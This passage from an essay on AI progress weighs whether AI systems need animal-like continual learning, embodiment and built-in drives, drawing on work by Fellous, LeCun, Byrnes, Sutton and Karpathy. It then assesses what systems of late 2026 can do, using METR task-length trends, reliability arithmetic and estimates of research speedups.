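Other groups have reduced forgetting directly. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues gave a language model a large table of memory slots and updated only the slots most specific to the new facts. They then measured how much the model's score fell on a test of older knowledge.

| Training method | Fall in score on older knowledge |
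|---|---|
| All weights | 89% |
| A small set of added weights | 71% |
| Selected memory slots | 11% |

The model learned the new facts about equally well in each case. The method reduces the overlap between memories, as the hippocampus is thought to do, but without imitating any cells.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model write its own study material about a passage and train on it. Its accuracy on questions about the passage, without the text in front of it, rose from 33% to 47%. But as it studied one passage after another, it did worse on questions about the earlier ones. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues use a model that is shown a worked example to teach a copy that isn't. They report that one model learned several skills in turn this way without losing the earlier ones.

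The gap is closing, but these experiments involve a few skills or a modest number of facts, while an employee may keep learning for forty years. Still, the results make it hard to argue that gradient-based networks must forget. Page suggests that AI systems may forget because they lack a basic operation he calls "attune", by which a system adjusts itself to what it encounters. Engineers seem able to add such an operation to existing networks.

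### What a body contributes

Fellous and colleagues identify three gaps between AI and animals and propose remedies from neuroscience for each.

| Gap | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|
| Acting in the physical world | Design the body and its controller together; learn by predicting the results of actions |
| Limited and brittle learning | Use memories that work at several speeds, signals that control when to learn, and layers of control |
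| Inefficient use of energy and data | Use sparse signals and compute only when something changes |

The first remedy shifts some of the brain's work to the body. Tendons store energy at one point in a stride and release it at another, so the nervous system has less to control. A fingertip has roughly 240 touch receptors per square centimetre, which detect texture, pressure and slip. Most robots, by contrast, are rigid, and separate teams design their hardware and software.

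Layered control keeps animals safe while they learn. The spinal cord pulls a hand away from a hot stove within a fraction of a second, the cerebellum adjusts movements more slowly, and the cortex plans ahead. When someone gets new glasses, the reflex that steadies their eyes is slightly wrong at first. The cerebellum corrects it over hours or days, and then the fast circuit produces the corrected reflex on its own.

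Fellous and colleagues accept that larger models may continue to improve, and say their programme will be useful "whether the current paradigm plateaus in three years or in fifteen." But they think scaling alone is unlikely to close the gaps. They say the most capable robot in a typical household is still a vacuum cleaner, and that no machine can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Robots have improved a lot under less demanding conditions. Legged robots that learned to walk in simulation can cross natural terrain, and in 2023 a drone trained by trial and error beat champion human pilots on a race course. The company Physical Intelligence reported in November 2025 that letting its robots learn from their own attempts and from human corrections more than doubled their working speed on the hardest tasks, which included making espresso. These machines learn by acting, as Fellous and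 colleagues recommend, but most have ordinary motors and artificial neural networks.

LeCun's approach relies on a world model, which predicts what will happen next and what different actions would change. He argues that predicting every pixel of a video wastes effort on details nobody could foresee, such as the movement of each leaf. His design turns each scene into a shorter description and predicts that instead. It minimises

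‖predicted description − actual description‖²

with safeguards to stop it from giving every scene the same description.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) tested this idea. It learned from more than a million hours of video and then from only 62 hours of robot recordings. In small trials in laboratories new to it, a robot arm guided by the model picked up a cup and put it in the right place on 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box on 65%. The model had evidently learned much of what it needed to know about objects from video. The result supports LeCun's claim that world models are useful and weakens the claim that a machine must learn about the physical world through its own body.

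The claim that general intelligence requires a body is also weaker than it sounds. In the longer workshop report, Fellous and colleagues define an embodied system as one, physical or simulated, that acts on its surroundings and responds to the results. A program that operates a computer, checks the results and tries again meets much of this definition. Fellous and colleagues also suggest that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and that a body could make it "actual". If both kinds could do the same work, the distinction between them would not concern capability.

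Human-level AI in the strict sense needs only cognitive abilities, though some of these, such as judging whether a shelf will hold, may be hard to learn without experience of objects. Transformative AI also needs physical work to get done, but the AI system itself does not need hands. People can carry out experiments that the system designs, and ordinary laboratory machines can do some of them, though both would be slower than skilled robots.

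### Drives and rewards

Bodies also give animals things to care about. A toddler learns to avoid a hot stove because touching it hurts. Fellous and colleagues think that such internal goals may be essential for a machine that explores a complicated environment, and that emotions serve as signals for learning. Embarrassment leads a presenter to avoid repeating a public mistake, but a language model's weights stay the same after it apologises for one.

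Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs Convergent Research, thinks AI researchers have paid too little attention to the objectives and rewards that guide the brain's learning. Language models mostly learn from a single simple objective, predicting the next token. In a December 2025 interview with Patel, Marblestone proposed that evolution built much of the brain's complexity into many specialised objectives and rewards, which operate in different parts of the brain and at different ages. On this view, the cortex could have a fairly simple design and still learn efficiently, because signals from the rest of the brain direct it towards what is worth learning.

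Marblestone draws on the work of Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now studies the safety of brain-like AI. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning part includes the cortex and cerebellum, makes up about 96% of the brain's volume, and starts life with almost no useful knowledge. The steering part, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, contains inborn drives and reactions.

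Fear of spiders shows how the steering and learning parts of the brain might work together. The steering part reacts to a small thing scuttling across the skin. The learning part learns to predict that reaction from whatever comes before it. Eventually the sentence "there is a spider on your back" is enough to make someone jump, although humans could not have evolved an innate reaction to English words.

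Byrnes expects human-level AI to come from a new learning algorithm similar to the cortex's, not from language models. He argues that human brains developed language, science and technology with no earlier civilisation to imitate, and he does not expect that language models could do the same. His claim is about the algorithm, so he does not think engineers need to copy neurons or whole brains.

Engineers can supply a reward function in other ways. They already train language models by rewarding correct proofs and working programs. They lack a good reward for things that are hard to check, such as a promising research question or a wise business decision. If Marblestone is right, the brain may contain useful hints about how to build one. But people learn to judge research questions from teachers, colleagues and results, not by instinct, and a machine could learn from those sources too.

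### Squirrels and ghosts

Sutton argues that language models are the wrong starting point for intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and he says a model that imitates text has no goal in the world and no way to find out whether it did the right thing. Animals, by contrast, act, see what happens and adjust. "Squirrels don't go to school," he says in Patel, *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, and he thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

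Patel replies that to understand how humans reached the Moon, we should look at what humans have that squirrels lack. He cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies how cultures accumulate skills. Nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to imitate the one before. Sutton agrees that people learn by imitation but regards it as a small addition to trial and error.

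Patel and Sutton also disagree about whether a system can start by imitating people. Patel points out that developers first train language models on text and then reward them for solving problems, and that such models have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answers that mathematics is a matter of calculation, whereas a system has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world. He accepts that developers could in principle start with human knowledge, but expects this to fail because, as he argued in *The Bitter Lesson*, researchers become too attached to such knowledge.

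That is a prediction about what researchers will do, and it sets no limit on what machines can do. Researchers now add trial and error to language models, which already goes some way towards what he recommends.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025) in response to the interview. He calls language models ghosts because they come from imitating what people have put on the internet, not from evolution. In a later interview quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he says he is "very hesitant to take inspiration" from brains because developers are not running the process that produced them. He would still like to make language models somewhat more like animals over time.

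Karpathy also returns to the comparison with flight, suggesting that ghosts may be to animals as planes are to birds (quoted in Hua, *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts*). The comparison suits his position because it allows for ghosts to transform the world without ever becoming animals, but it doesn't show that they will.

### What the systems of late 2026 can do

Mathematics is the clearest success for ghosts. GPT-6 Astra achieved its FrontierMath score with no body and fixed weights, so research-level mathematics does not require learning as animals do. But Sutton had already treated mathematics as a separate case, and Sutskever's objection concerns how much practice a model needs, which a high score after enormous practice does not answer.

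Long tasks are a better test of continual learning, because they eventually become too long to fit in a context window. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the hours a skilled person would need. In 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If notes and long contexts are poor substitutes for memory, the trend should flatten once tasks take weeks or months.

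Such lengths are hard to measure because timing a month-long task requires paying skilled people for months. METR's tasks also have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring, unlike much office work. Succeeding half the time is not good enough for many jobs.

Reliability is a particular weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62.5% on the spreadsheet test, which required five correct attempts in a row. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, that score would mean a success rate of about 91% per attempt. At that rate, the model would complete a job with twenty such steps correctly only 15% of the time, unless it noticed and corrected its mistakes.

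The evidence on AI research matters most, because a system that could do it well might supply whatever else is missing. OpenAI's "high" rating of GPT-6.2 Astra for this ability is only the company's own judgement, and figures for the share of research that AI does are easy to misread. If AI does a share s of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, research speeds up by a factor of

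1 ÷ (1 − s)

Automating 25% of research work makes research only 1.3 times as fast, and automating 80% makes it five times as fast. Even these speedups assume people spend no time checking the results. A model may also write most of the code while people still choose nearly all of the research questions.

People who use AI can also misjudge its effect. In a 2025 METR experiment, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models, but the programmers' misjudgment is a good reason to prefer measured results to impressions.

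If AI substantially speeds up research, the arguments of Sutton, Byrnes and Sutskever will give less reason to expect delay. Each thinks that AI lacks a better way of learning, and finding one is a research problem. Researchers can test new learning methods on small networks within hours and have a computer score the results. Language models have improved fastest at this kind of work, so they might help to discover how animals learn before anyone has built a machine that learns the same way.
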